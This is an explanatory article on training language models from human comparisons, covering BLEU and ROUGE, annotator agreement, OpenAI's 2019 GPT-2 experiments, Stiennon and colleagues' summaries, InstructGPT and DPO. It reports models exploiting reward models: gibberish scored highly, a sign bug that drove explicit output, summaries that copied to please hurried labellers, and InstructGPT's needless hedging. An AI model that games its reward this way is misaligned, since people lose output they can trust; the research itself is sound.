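*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) divides tasks more practically into easy-to-verify, hard-to-verify and non-verifiable ones. A hard-to-verify task can have a definite answer that a simple program fails to recognise. For example, $x^2 - 1$ and $(x - 1)(x + 1)$ are the same answer in different forms, and answers such as matrices or piecewise functions can vary in form in far more complicated ways.

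### Making part of a task checkable

The boundary between verifiable and judgement-only tasks moves as people find new ways to check things. Usually they can check only part of a task:

| Task | What a program or a source can check | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Short story | Length, required characters, forbidden words | Whether it is a good story |
| Summary | Length, and whether quotations match the original | Which points to include |
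| Specialist question | The final answer against a reference, or a claim against a document found by search | Whether the explanation is clear, and anything experts dispute |
| Code | Whether it passes the tests | Whether the tests cover what the user wanted |
| Proof | Every step, if someone writes it in a formal language | Whether the formal statement matches the intended one |
| Moral advice | The factual claims it relies on | How to weigh the values involved |

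Even the early OpenAI experiments on text combined human judgement with an automatic check. In *Fine-tuning language models from human preferences*, labellers judged how happy a story continuation was, while a program checked for a full stop within a certain range near the end. Continuations without one received a fixed score of −1, however happy they were.

Rephrasing a question can also make it checkable. The labeller who couldn't judge a method for finding generators could have asked the model for a generator modulo 7 instead. If the model answers 3, a program can multiply out the powers and confirm it. But this checks only one result, which a model could get right even if it couldn't give a method that works for larger numbers.

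Reference answers can be used to check more responses when the verifier is a language model. Aggarwal and colleagues compared a rule-based program for checking mathematical answers with o3, an OpenAI model. They collected 168 cases in which the two disagreed about whether an answer matched the reference, and people judged o3 to be right in 94% of them. This doesn't give the overall error rate of either, because the researchers looked only at disagreements, but it does show that a model can recognise equivalent answers that fixed rules miss. Checking with a model again means relying on a judge that makes mistakes, though comparing an answer with a reference is easier than judging it without one.

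*From Unverifiable Domain Text to Cross-Lingual RLVR via Code-Switched Task Synthesis* (2026) turns raw documents from specialist fields into multiple-choice questions about a missing passage. The original document supplies the answer key, so no expert has to write one.

However, the multiple-choice format can change what a task measures, because a model can do well on the checkable version without being able to do the original. When Aggarwal and colleagues removed the answer options from a set of mathematics and engineering questions, o3's score fell from 69.1% to 62.9%, and the score of Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, fell from 69.3% to 55.6%. Some drop is expected, since the models could no longer guess from the options. But in one example, Qwen3-235B worked backwards from the options to the correct choice, and without them it made false assumptions and got the answer wrong.

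### Why reference texts don't fill the gap

In translation and summarization, researchers have long dealt with the missing answer key by asking a person to write one good answer, the reference, and measuring how much of its wording a system's attempt shares. BLEU, the usual measure for translation, counts how many of the attempt's words, and runs of two, three and four words, also occur in the reference. It combines the four shares by multiplying them and taking the fourth root, and lowers the score if the attempt is too short. ROUGE, the usual measure for summaries, is a family of scores that look mainly in the other direction. ROUGE-1 counts how many of the reference's words occur in the attempt, ROUGE-2 does the same for pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. (Published ROUGE scores often also take into account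 how much of the attempt occurs in the reference.)

Take the reference "The plane is stuck in China because of bad weather" and two attempts at the same summary:

| Attempt | Shared words | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storms have left the aircraft grounded in China | the, in, China | 3/10 = 0.30 | 1/9 = 0.11 | 0 |
| The plane is stuck in Chile because of bad weather | all but "China" | 9/10 = 0.90 | 7/9 = 0.78 | 0.66 |

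The accurate summary gets a BLEU score of zero because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference, while the summary with the wrong country scores well on every measure. Several references would help a little, since one of them might contain "aircraft" or "grounded". For the story about the bear and the seal, no practical number of references would cover all the good answers.

Real summaries show the same problem. In *Fine-tuning language models from human preferences*, a model trained to imitate the reference summaries of news articles had an average ROUGE score of 31.1, against 28.7 for a model trained on comparisons. But labellers preferred the second model's summary for 80% of the articles. The researchers suspected that their labellers had favoured copied sentences, so this doesn't prove that ROUGE was wrong. Stiennon and colleagues supervised their labellers much more closely,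 so their evidence is better. When they compared summaries from models trained only to imitate references, ROUGE gave the labellers' choice the higher score about 57% of the time. For summaries from their better model, trained on comparisons, the figure fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

The references may also be poor. In the 2019 experiments, labellers preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written reference summary in 89% of cases. Stiennon and colleagues also found that their labellers preferred the opening sentences and, after checking the result by hand, generally agreed with them. When attempts are scored by their similarity to a reference, an attempt can therefore score badly because it is better than the reference.

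### How often do people agree?

When there is no answer key, researchers can still measure how often two people make the same choice. The raw percentage needs a correction, because two people who choose at random agree half the time when there are two options and a quarter of the time when there are four. If $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_c$ is the rate expected by chance, then

$$\text{corrected agreement} = \frac{p_o - p_c}{1 - p_c}$$

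Agreement rates can be corrected for chance so that random choices score 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. Two people who agree 62% of the time on four options score (0.62 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.49. Two people who agree 73% of the time on two options score slightly lower, at (0.73 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.46, even though their uncorrected rate is higher.

The table applies the correction to three OpenAI projects. The 2019 figures come from *Fine-tuning language models from human preferences*, the 2020 figures from Stiennon and colleagues, and the 2022 figures from Ouyang and colleagues.

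| Task | Who made the choices | Options | Raw agreement | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy story continuations, 2019 | Two authors | 4 | 62% | 0.49 |
| | An author and a labeller | 4 | 44% | 0.25 |
| | Two labellers | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts, 2019 | Two authors | 4 | 61% | 0.48 |
| | An author and a labeller | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| | Two labellers | 4 | 46% | 0.28 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts, 2020 | Two researchers | 2 | 73% | 0.46 |
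| | A researcher and a labeller | 2 | 77% | 0.54 |
| | Two labellers | 2 | 72% | 0.44 |
| Summaries of news articles, 2020 | Two labellers | 2 | 66.9% | 0.34 |
| Instructions of many kinds, 2022 | Two labellers who supplied training data | 2 | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| | Two labellers who supplied none | 2 | 77.3% | 0.55 |

After the correction, the researchers agreed with each other about equally well in 2019 and 2020, but the labellers improved a great deal. Stiennon and colleagues had trained them on shared examples, explained the researchers' own choices, answered questions in a chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. Part of the improvement came from selection, because labellers had to agree with the researchers to keep their jobs. The 2020 comparison between researchers and labellers also left out pairs on which either person was indifferent. No formula fully corrects for the difference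 between choosing the best of four summaries and choosing between two.

More recent datasets collect several judgements of each pair. Zhang and colleagues studied two of them, both made up mainly of open-ended requests from real users. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of replies, each compared by four people. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five people rated each reply from 1 to 5, so the difference between a person's two ratings shows which reply they preferred. The researchers classed 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 as "diverging", meaning that people disagreed about which reply was better and at least one person had more than a slight preference. Agreement corrected for chance was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. These figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table, because they also account for how strongly each person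 preferred a reply.

Agreement between annotators can look much better after the data is cleaned. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) collected direct comparisons, and agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.489 for the raw judgements. It rose to 0.843 after the researchers kept only the three most similar judgements of each pair and removed pairs on which opinions still differed widely. Much of this rise is automatic, because the procedure removes disagreement before measuring agreement.

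### What low agreement does and doesn't prove

Low agreement between labellers does not prove that a task has no right answer. If two labellers independently pick the better attempt with the same probability $p$, they agree with probability $p^2 + (1 - p)^2$. In the Bradley–Terry model, a score gap of 1 gives a $p$ of 73%, so the two labellers agree only 61% of the time, even though a single true order exists. For them to agree 73% of the time, $p$ must be about 84%.

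In the work of Stiennon and colleagues, agreement between researchers depended heavily on which summaries they were comparing. They agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, where both summaries came from the same trained model, and about 80% on the easiest, where one summary came from a model and the other was the human reference. When they discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%. Much of the original disagreement must have come from things people had missed or understood differently, though some researchers may have given way to a colleague.

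Judgements can still be useful when agreement is low. Taking the most common choice of three labellers instead of a single labeller's choice raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, which suggests that many individual errors cancelled out. Leaving out the labellers who agreed least with others did not improve the reward model. However, a majority vote can't produce a correct answer to a question about values, because it only shows which answer more labellers chose.

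In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) use agreement to estimate how strongly people prefer one reply, but warn that such signals are often noisy and affected by other factors. A split vote may mean that everyone found the two replies nearly equal, or that people had strong, opposing preferences. Zhang and colleagues could partly separate these cases because their data included the strength of each preference. In 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, each reply had at least one person who clearly preferred it. Near-ties can't easily explain those pairs. Zhang and colleagues attribute most disagreement in the two datasets to unclear prompts and personal taste rather than mistakes.

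A better test is to change the conditions and see whether agreement rises. If experts agree on an answer that divided contractors, the contractors probably lacked knowledge. If a more precise instruction increases agreement, the original instruction left a trade-off unresolved, though the new agreement reflects the choice of whoever wrote the more precise version. If people still disagree after seeing the same information and discussing it, the cause is more likely to be taste or values.

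Even high agreement doesn't show that labellers are right, because they can share a mistake. On the 2019 Reddit summaries, two labellers agreed with each other 46% of the time, while a labeller and an author agreed 38% of the time. With margins of error of 2 and 5 points, the gap could be due to chance, but it would also be expected if the labellers had followed a common rule that the authors never intended.

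## What happened when comparisons were tried on text?

*Fine-tuning language models from human preferences* reports 2019 experiments at OpenAI that used comparisons on four text tasks. In the two style tasks, the model continued a short book excerpt by about a sentence, and labellers picked the most "positive and happy" continuation in one task and the most "vividly descriptive" in the other. The other two tasks were summarizing news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and summarizing Reddit posts. Reddit users often end a long post with their own summary after "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). The researchers added the same letters to the end of every post and article, and the model continued with a summary of up to 75 tokens.

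The model was a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The reward model began as a copy of the same network with a new final layer that outputs a single score, so it could process language before it was trained on any labels.

### From a choice among four to a score

To learn from choices among four attempts, the researchers extended the Bradley–Terry model from two options to four. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_0$ to $y_3$ for the attempts and $r(x, y)$ for the score of an attempt. The predicted chance that a labeller picks attempt $y_b$ is

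$$P(b) = \frac{e^{r(x, y_b)}}{e^{r(x, y_0)} + e^{r(x, y_1)} + e^{r(x, y_2)} + e^{r(x, y_3)}}$$

and each choice adds $-\log P(b)$ to the loss. Suppose the four scores are 2, 1, 0 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1, which add up to 12.11, so the chance that the labeller picks the first attempt is 7.39 / 12.11, or 61%. The second has a 22% chance and the last two have 8% each. A labeller who picks the first attempt adds 0.49 to the loss, and one who picks the last adds 2.49.

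With only two attempts, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. Choosing one attempt out of four shows that it beats the other three, but not how those three rank against each other.

### The KL penalty

Training the policy on the reward model's score alone would have produced unreadable text. When the researchers tried this on a smaller model, it continued a passage about a woman's love for a man with strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The reward model had learned to score readable text, and it gave high scores to gibberish unlike anything in its training data.

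To prevent this, they subtracted a penalty from the score whenever the policy became more likely than the original model to write a given text. If $\pi$ is the policy and $\rho$ the original model, the reward that the policy receives for attempt $y$ is

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

where $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose training has made the policy 1,000 times as likely as the original model to write a certain summary. The logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9. For news articles the researchers set $\beta$ to 0.1, so this summary loses 0.69 points, and for Reddit posts they set it to 0.03, so it loses 0.21. The summary is worth the change only if its score is high enough to make up for the loss. The average of the logarithm over everything the policy writes is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability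 distribution is from another, which gives the KL penalty its name.

On the style tasks, the researchers chose how far the policy should be from the original model, and a program adjusted $\beta$ by at most 2% at a time to keep it at that distance. For happy continuations the distance was 10, in units based on natural logarithms. Over a 24-token continuation, this means the policy was typically about 1.5 times as likely as the original model to choose each token it wrote.

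The penalty kept the policy's output varied and stopped the policy from moving far outside the range of texts that the reward model could score reliably. On the style tasks it also defined part of the goal, because labellers judged only how happy or vivid a continuation was and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic. The robot experiments had no similar penalty because the robots started untrained, with no useful behaviour to preserve.

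A programming error during the project showed how well the penalty preserved fluent writing. The error reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced nonsense. But it also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model kept writing natural language while training pushed it towards whatever labellers liked least. The researchers had instructed labellers to treat sexually explicit text as very bad, and the model soon wrote only that, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

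### Style needed about as many labels as an Atari game

Because there was no true reward to measure against, the researchers built an artificial one for one experiment. They trained a classifier to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones, treated its score as the true reward, and had a program pick the continuation with the highest score. With 20,000 to 60,000 of these synthetic choices, a small version of GPT-2 did nearly as well as when it trained directly on the classifier's score. Learning from comparisons therefore worked on text, at least for a reward of this kind.

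People's choices were a better guide than the classifier. Labellers preferred the model tuned on 5,000 human choices, each among four continuations, to the untuned model for 88% of excerpts when judging happiness and 86% when judging description. They also preferred it to a model trained on the classifier's score for 77% of excerpts, probably because happy scenes in novels don't read much like positive product reviews.

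One excerpt ends with three people walking up to a police station counter, where a senior constable is studying some papers. The untuned model continued with a polite request to speak to the police officer. In one of the tuned model's continuations, the constable stands up and smiles, "obviously pleased to see them".

More labels hardly helped, as the model trained on 5,000 choices was preferred 48% of the time over one trained on 20,000. For the happiness task, 2,500 choices were enough. It also made no difference whether labellers kept judging new text during training or judged only the untuned model's text beforehand, although this had mattered in Pong. The researchers suggest that style was easier because the language model needed little data to learn it. Earlier work had found that such models can learn to recognise sentiment from very few examples.

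These percentages come from the same pool of labellers whose choices had trained the model, so they show that the model learned what those people would pick. When the goal is to make a single sentence sound happy, this is close to what the researchers wanted, since anyone can check the result by reading it.

### Summaries that copied

For summaries, the researchers collected 60,000 choices and kept asking while the policy trained, retraining the reward model 19 times along the way. They then showed labellers summaries from two sources for each of 1,024 posts or articles and counted which source a majority of three labellers preferred:

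| The model trained on 60,000 choices against | Reddit posts won | News articles won |
|---|---|---|
| The untuned model | 96% | 91% |
| A model trained to imitate human summaries | 97% | 80% |
| The human-written reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The first three rows are weak evidence that a fairly small language model wrote far better summaries than people did, because a program that copies the opening of the text did even better (last row). The researchers found that their model mostly copied too. On Reddit posts, 71% of the sentences in its summaries came word for word from the post, and on news articles 98% did.

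The fine-tuned model varied what it copied. On Reddit, 28% of its summaries began with the same three words as the post, but only 0.2% did when the post opened with a greeting such as "hi" or "hey". OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), calls the models "smart copiers" for this reason. However, the untuned model also skipped greetings, so this doesn't show that the reward model had learned anything beyond rewarding copied sentences.

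The researchers gave two explanations. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The instructions told labellers to mark down summaries with information that wasn't in the text, and said nothing against copying. The untuned model sometimes copied, those summaries were accurate, labellers chose them, and training reinforced the habit. To check accuracy, the researchers read 30 summaries from each model on each dataset and counted those that made only statements the source supported:

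| Summaries from | Sentences copied, Reddit | Sentences copied, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The untuned model | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| A model trained to imitate human summaries | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| The same model, then trained on 60,000 choices | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| The untuned model, trained on 60,000 choices | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

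The models that paraphrased often swapped names or joined parts of different sentences into a false one, so a labeller who cared about accuracy had good reason to prefer the model that copied.

But accuracy can't explain why labellers also preferred copied text to the human-written summaries. The researchers read those summaries and judged them accurate and better at conveying the overall message. Their other explanation is that labellers used copying as a shortcut, since spotting a copied sentence is quicker than carefully checking a paraphrase against the source. OpenAI described the labellers' rule as "if the summary copies, then select it". Labellers comparing backflips didn't need such a shortcut, because watching the clips was already quick.

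Labellers judged summaries from the current policy, so their answers had to come back within about 30 minutes. By the time the researchers noticed a careless labeller, the reward model had often already learned from the bad answers. The results were also noisy. On Reddit posts, the model trained on 60,000 choices won only 40% of its contests with a model trained on 30,000, the opposite of what we would expect if more labels help. The researchers concluded that data quality had limited them and decided to collect labels in large batches in future.

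### Changing the labelling

Stiennon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2019 project, returned to Reddit summaries in 2020 with that plan. Labellers compared a large batch of summary pairs while the models stayed fixed. The researchers then retrained the reward model on all the labels so far, trained a new policy and sent its summaries out for labelling. Working in batches gave them time to find bad labels before those labels did any harm.

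They also changed what a labeller did with each pair. Before seeing the post, labellers read each summary and wrote down what they took it to mean. This step exposed ambiguities that someone who had just read the post might miss. Labellers then read the post and compared the summaries, marking on a nine-point scale how sure they were that one was better. Reading the summaries first also made the old shortcut less useful, since labellers couldn't tell whether a sentence was copied until they had read the post.

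The new instructions listed six qualities roughly in order of importance: capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, serving the post's purpose, conciseness and style. They gave no hard rules for trading one quality off against another, which labellers were expected to learn from practice and feedback. Labellers earned an hourly wage, so they had less reason to hurry. Between 10% and 20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could see who disagreed with whom and discuss it with them, sometimes on video calls.

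The models also changed, to GPT-3-style models with 1.3 or 6.7 billion parameters that had first learned to imitate summaries written by Reddit users. The KL penalty now measured the distance from the model produced by this first step.

After training on 64,832 comparisons, the smaller model wrote summaries that labellers preferred to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time. For a model about ten times its size that was trained only to imitate, the figure was 43%. The larger model trained on comparisons did better still. Some of its lead came from writing longer summaries, which can include more of the post, but after a correction for length, labellers still preferred its summaries to the users' own about 65% of the time. When labellers rated summaries from 1 to 7, they gave a 7 to 45% of the summaries from the larger model trained on comparisons, 23% of the users' own and 20% of those from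 the imitation model of the same size. The summaries improved most in how much of the important information they covered.

The 61% win rate is much better evidence than the 96% from 2019. In 2019, labellers preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the user's own summary in 97% of cases. Stiennon and colleagues used a filtered version of the same collection, and their labellers thought poorly of summaries that copied from the post. Because the posts were much the same, the 2019 figure must mostly reflect how people judged the summaries.

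It's less clear how much of the models' improvement came from the labelling, because Stiennon and colleagues changed the models' size and starting point at the same time. The 2019 results suggest that the starting point mattered a good deal. Even with the old labels, the model that had learned to imitate human summaries before training on choices copied only 6% of its sentences when summarizing Reddit posts.

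The researchers also tested what the reward model had learned. When they swapped the people in a summary, so that the boyfriend had done what the girlfriend did, for example, the larger reward model scored the correct version higher 97% of the time. When labellers improved summaries with small edits, it scored the edited version higher in 83% of cases, almost as often as a separate group of people preferred it. But when an edit had shortened the summary, it scored the improved version higher only 63% of the time, against 76% for people. The model had learned much of what makes a summary right, but also a bias towards length. Training too heavily to increase its score made the summaries worse, a problem known as over-optimisation.

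### From Reddit to the news

The robot experiments had trained a separate policy for each task. Stiennon and colleagues tested whether their models, trained to summarize Reddit posts, had learned something more general by having them summarize CNN and Daily Mail articles with no further training. Labellers rated the summaries from 1 to 7 because the Reddit models' summaries were about half as long as typical news summaries, and a direct comparison would have been hard to interpret.

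On news articles, the model trained on Reddit comparisons did much better than one that had only imitated Reddit summaries. It came close to a model of the same size trained on news summaries, although it had not been trained on any. Its reward model agreed with labellers about news summaries almost as often as they agreed with one another. The models had evidently learned something about summaries in general from comparisons on one kind of text. Summarising news is still fairly similar to summarising Reddit posts, because both involve writing a short account of a longer text.

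Labellers spent thousands of hours on the comparisons, and training the larger policy took the equivalent of about 320 days on a single graphics processor. The researchers lacked the money and time to test whether the same effort spent writing excellent summaries for the model to imitate would have worked as well, and beating a model that imitates ordinary Reddit users doesn't answer that question.

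### Any instruction

A summary has a fairly definite purpose, but Ouyang and colleagues went on to train GPT-3 on users' requests of many kinds, including stories, questions, lists of ideas and rewriting. Labellers had to work out what the user wanted before they could judge which reply came closer to it. They were instructed to infer this from the request and to skip the request if it was very unclear.

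Training had three stages. About 40 contractors first wrote good replies for the model to imitate, producing about 13,000 examples, some of which used prompts from customers. They then ranked the model's replies to 33,000 other prompts to train a reward model. Finally, the model was trained on the reward model's score with a KL penalty, using 31,000 prompts that needed no labels.

To save reading time, labellers ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ replies contains $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons. For example, ranking four replies in the order A, B, C, D gives six comparisons: A beats B, C and D; B beats C and D; and C beats D. Ranking nine replies gives 36. A ranking also records the order of the replies below the best one, which a choice of the best of four does not.

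But 36 comparisons from one ranking are not worth as much as 36 separate ones, because they all concern the same nine replies. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, each reply came up as many as eight times in a single pass through the data, and the reward model began to memorise the replies instead of learning what made them good. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and dividing their total loss by the number of pairs:

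$$\text{loss}(r) = -\frac{1}{K(K-1)/2} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the better reply of a pair, $y_l$ is the worse, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ converts the difference between their scores into the Bradley–Terry probability. The reward model now had to process each reply only once, and it predicted new comparisons much better.

The resulting models, called InstructGPT, produced the best-known result of this early work. Labellers preferred replies from the version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, labellers preferred InstructGPT's replies 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions.

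Part of this lead came from the contractors' written replies, which alone had taught GPT-3 to answer requests rather than just continue web text. A fairer test of the comparisons is InstructGPT against the 175-billion-parameter model that had only imitated those replies. Labellers preferred InstructGPT in about 73% of cases, a smaller but still large lead.

People who had supplied none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had. The researchers also divided their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the fifth group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they had learned from. So the models had learned more than the quirks of particular people. But the new labellers came from the same hiring firms, and most of those who supplied the training data were English speakers in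 the United States or Southeast Asia.

InstructGPT also showed some evidence of improvement beyond the labellers' overall preference. On tasks such as summarization, where a reply should use only the information supplied, its replies contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When prompted to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic replies than GPT-3. It was no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias.

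Some of InstructGPT's failures came from what labellers had learned to reward. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that the result was impossible to predict accurately, though the pumpkin would almost certainly be destroyed. The instructions had told labellers to reward replies that admit uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned to favour such replies too broadly. Labellers also put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A reply that helped with a harmful request could therefore be preferred in training and marked down in the evaluation.

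The new training also made the model worse at some standard language tests, including translation from French. A larger KL penalty, which keeps the model closer to its earlier behavior, greatly lowered the reward and still didn't restore the old scores on every test. Mixing in some of GPT-3's original training text worked better, though scores on translation and two reading tests remained below their former level.

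### Learning from the pairs directly

The three projects needed a reward model and a reinforcement learning algorithm to turn comparisons into a trained policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a much simpler procedure can use the same pairs. It rests on a known result about the KL penalty. For any reward $r$, the policy that does best after the penalty is

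$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

The best policy thus takes the original model's probabilities, raises those of replies with high scores and lowers the rest. $Z(x)$ is a number that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to 1. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around to get the reward from the policy:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

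Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible reply. But it is the same for all replies to one prompt, like the constants that comparisons can't determine, so it cancels in the difference between two scores. What remains is a prediction of the labeller's choice that depends only on the two language models:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\rho(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\rho(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

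Training adjusts the policy until these predictions fit the recorded choices. At the start the policy equals the original model, so every prediction is 50%. Suppose training then makes the preferred reply twice as likely as before and the rejected one half as likely. With $\beta$ at 1, the prediction rises to 80%. With $\beta$ at 0.1 it rises only to 53%, so the policy has to move much further from the original model to fit the same choice. Training gives the most weight to pairs that the policy still puts in the wrong order. When the researchers left out this weighting, the model's text could become incoherent.

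"Direct Preference Optimization" tested a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning on the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected, using a model with about 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred the new method's summaries to the Reddit users' own about 61% of the time, against 57% for reinforcement learning with a reward model. When the two methods were compared directly, human volunteers chose the new one in 58% of cases. GPT-4 chose it in 54% of cases when the prompt also asked which summary was more concise, and in 47% when it didn't. These results suggest that the simpler method works about as well as reinforcement learning at this model size, but they are weaker evidence that it works clearly better.

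Direct preference optimisation is simpler, but it normally learns from a fixed set of pairs, so labellers can't correct the policy when it starts to write something new, as they could in the Atari experiments. It also produces no separate reward model. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, point out that a reward model can be reused to rank or filter other replies, and that people can examine it independently of the policy.

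### What carried over, and what is still in use

The 2017 training loop carried over to text, with changes. Training had to start from a model that could already write, with a penalty to keep it from losing that ability. From 2020, the researchers also trained the model to imitate human examples before anyone compared its attempts. With these changes, comparisons improved short continuations, summaries and replies to general requests. The results were less trustworthy when the task was harder to judge. Labellers could quickly tell whether a sentence was happy, and a few thousand choices from hurried contractors were enough to teach the model to write happy ones. For summaries, which were harder to judge, 60,000 choices from such labellers taught the model to copy from the source text.

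Only the artificial test with Amazon reviews and the checks on accuracy measured how close a model came to its goal independently of people's opinions. The researchers also collected too little of any other kind of feedback to show that comparisons were the best use of a labeller's time. Stiennon and colleagues suggested asking labellers to edit a summary or explain their choice. In 2019 the researchers had suggested asking labellers to describe what was wrong with a summary, because two people who disagree about its worst fault may still agree that both faults are real.

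Researchers still use the same framework. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) uses the standard setup of a hidden human reward, pairwise labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model, and a KL penalty, and examines which pairs are worth a labeller's time. Oprea and Bâra trained ten language models on a public set of comparisons from Anthropic and found that none could predict the choices well. All scored below 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best model reached 0.84 when the researchers added four facts about each reply, including its length and whether it was a refusal.

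*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for the later stages of training a language model, includes reinforcement learning on a reward model but uses no new human labels. A publicly available reward model supplies all the scores, with a penalty for length. The prompts come from the same Anthropic collection, but the policy never trains on the choices people made between the replies. These three works show that comparisons are still a normal part of published methods. None of them describes how developers train the most capable models, so they can't show how much of a commercial model's behaviour now comes from people choosing between two replies.

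## Is comparing two texts better than rating each one?

In an earlier version of the 2019 task, OpenAI's labellers rated each text from 1 to 10, before the task was changed to choosing the best of four. *Fine-tuning language models from human preferences* gives several reasons for abandoning ratings. Two good labellers often put texts in much the same order but used different parts of the scale, so the researchers had to convert their ratings before combining them. The ratings also drifted during training, because labellers adjusted their standards as they got used to the policy's newer texts. And if many ratings fell on a few values, such as 7 and 8, a careless labeller could pass the quality checks by, for example, giving every text one of those values.

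The paper gives no figures for these problems. The 2017 ablation tested comparisons against perfect scores, not human ratings, so neither project measured how people's comparisons and ratings differ. Researchers who measured this found a much smaller advantage for comparisons than these reports suggest, and on some tasks ratings worked better.

### The case for each

Labellers don't need to share a rating scale to compare two texts. If a strict labeller would give two summaries a 3 and a 4, and a lenient one would give them a 7 and an 8, both will pick the second summary. Comparing can also reveal small differences. A labeller might give two summaries a 6 each and notice only when reading them side by side that one leaves out why the writer is asking for advice.

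A rating can carry more information than a comparison. A choice between two texts has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most 1 bit. A rating from 1 to 10 has ten, so it can carry up to $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits. But if a labeller only gives 7s and 8s, each rating carries at most 1 bit, so bunched ratings can lose most of this advantage.

Ratings also take less work when there are many attempts to rank. For 100 attempts, labellers give 100 ratings, but comparing every pair takes 4,950 comparisons. In practice, labellers don't have to compare every pair, and if each attempt appears in 16 pairs, 800 comparisons cover all 100. With only two attempts, one comparison replaces two ratings, though the labeller has to read both texts either way.

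Unlike comparisons within a prompt, ratings can show whether both replies to a prompt are bad and how replies to different prompts compare. This works only if labellers apply the same standards to every prompt.

### A test on translations

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, tested ratings and pairwise comparisons on machine translation. They selected 400 German passages from TED talks, each with two English translations from different systems, so that the two translations were similar in length but different in quality. Sixteen university students rated the 800 translations one at a time from 1 to 5. Fourteen compared the 400 pairs and could also answer "no preference". All of them knew both languages well and saw the German original but no reference translation. A quarter of the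 items appeared twice so the researchers could check whether each person answered consistently.

They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance:

| Agreement | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Between people | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Between people, after adjusting for each person's use of the scale | 0.28 | Not applicable |
| Of people with themselves | 0.40 | 0.51 |
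| Between the most self-consistent people only | 0.51 (8 of 16 people) | 0.39 (5 of 14 people) |
| Between people, without the most disputed translations | 0.32 | 0.35 |

The last two figures for ratings are adjusted for how each person uses the scale. The researchers subtracted a person's average rating from each of their ratings and divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely that person's ratings spread. Someone who rates three translations 3, 4 and 5 and someone who rates them 1, 3 and 5 both end up with −1, 0 and 1. This corrects for strict and lenient raters, but it can't separate translations that a person rated the same. Comparisons have no equivalent adjustment.

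People agreed with themselves more when comparing, as OpenAI's experience would suggest, but with so few people the difference could be due to chance. The students also found comparing slightly easier, giving it 5.7 on average against 4.8 for rating, on a scale where 10 means very easy. When rating, they had trouble weighing different kinds of error and judging long sentences with few but serious mistakes. When comparing, they struggled with translations that were similar or similarly bad.

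A later review, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020), uses the figures of 0.51 and 0.39 to argue that ratings are more reliable. This is weak evidence, because the two methods were level before the researchers left out half or more of the participants. When they left out disputed translations instead, comparisons came out slightly ahead. The review also claims that nobody had evaluated how reliable comparisons were in OpenAI's work on text, but both OpenAI projects reported how often labellers agreed. Neither project published a test of comparisons against ratings.

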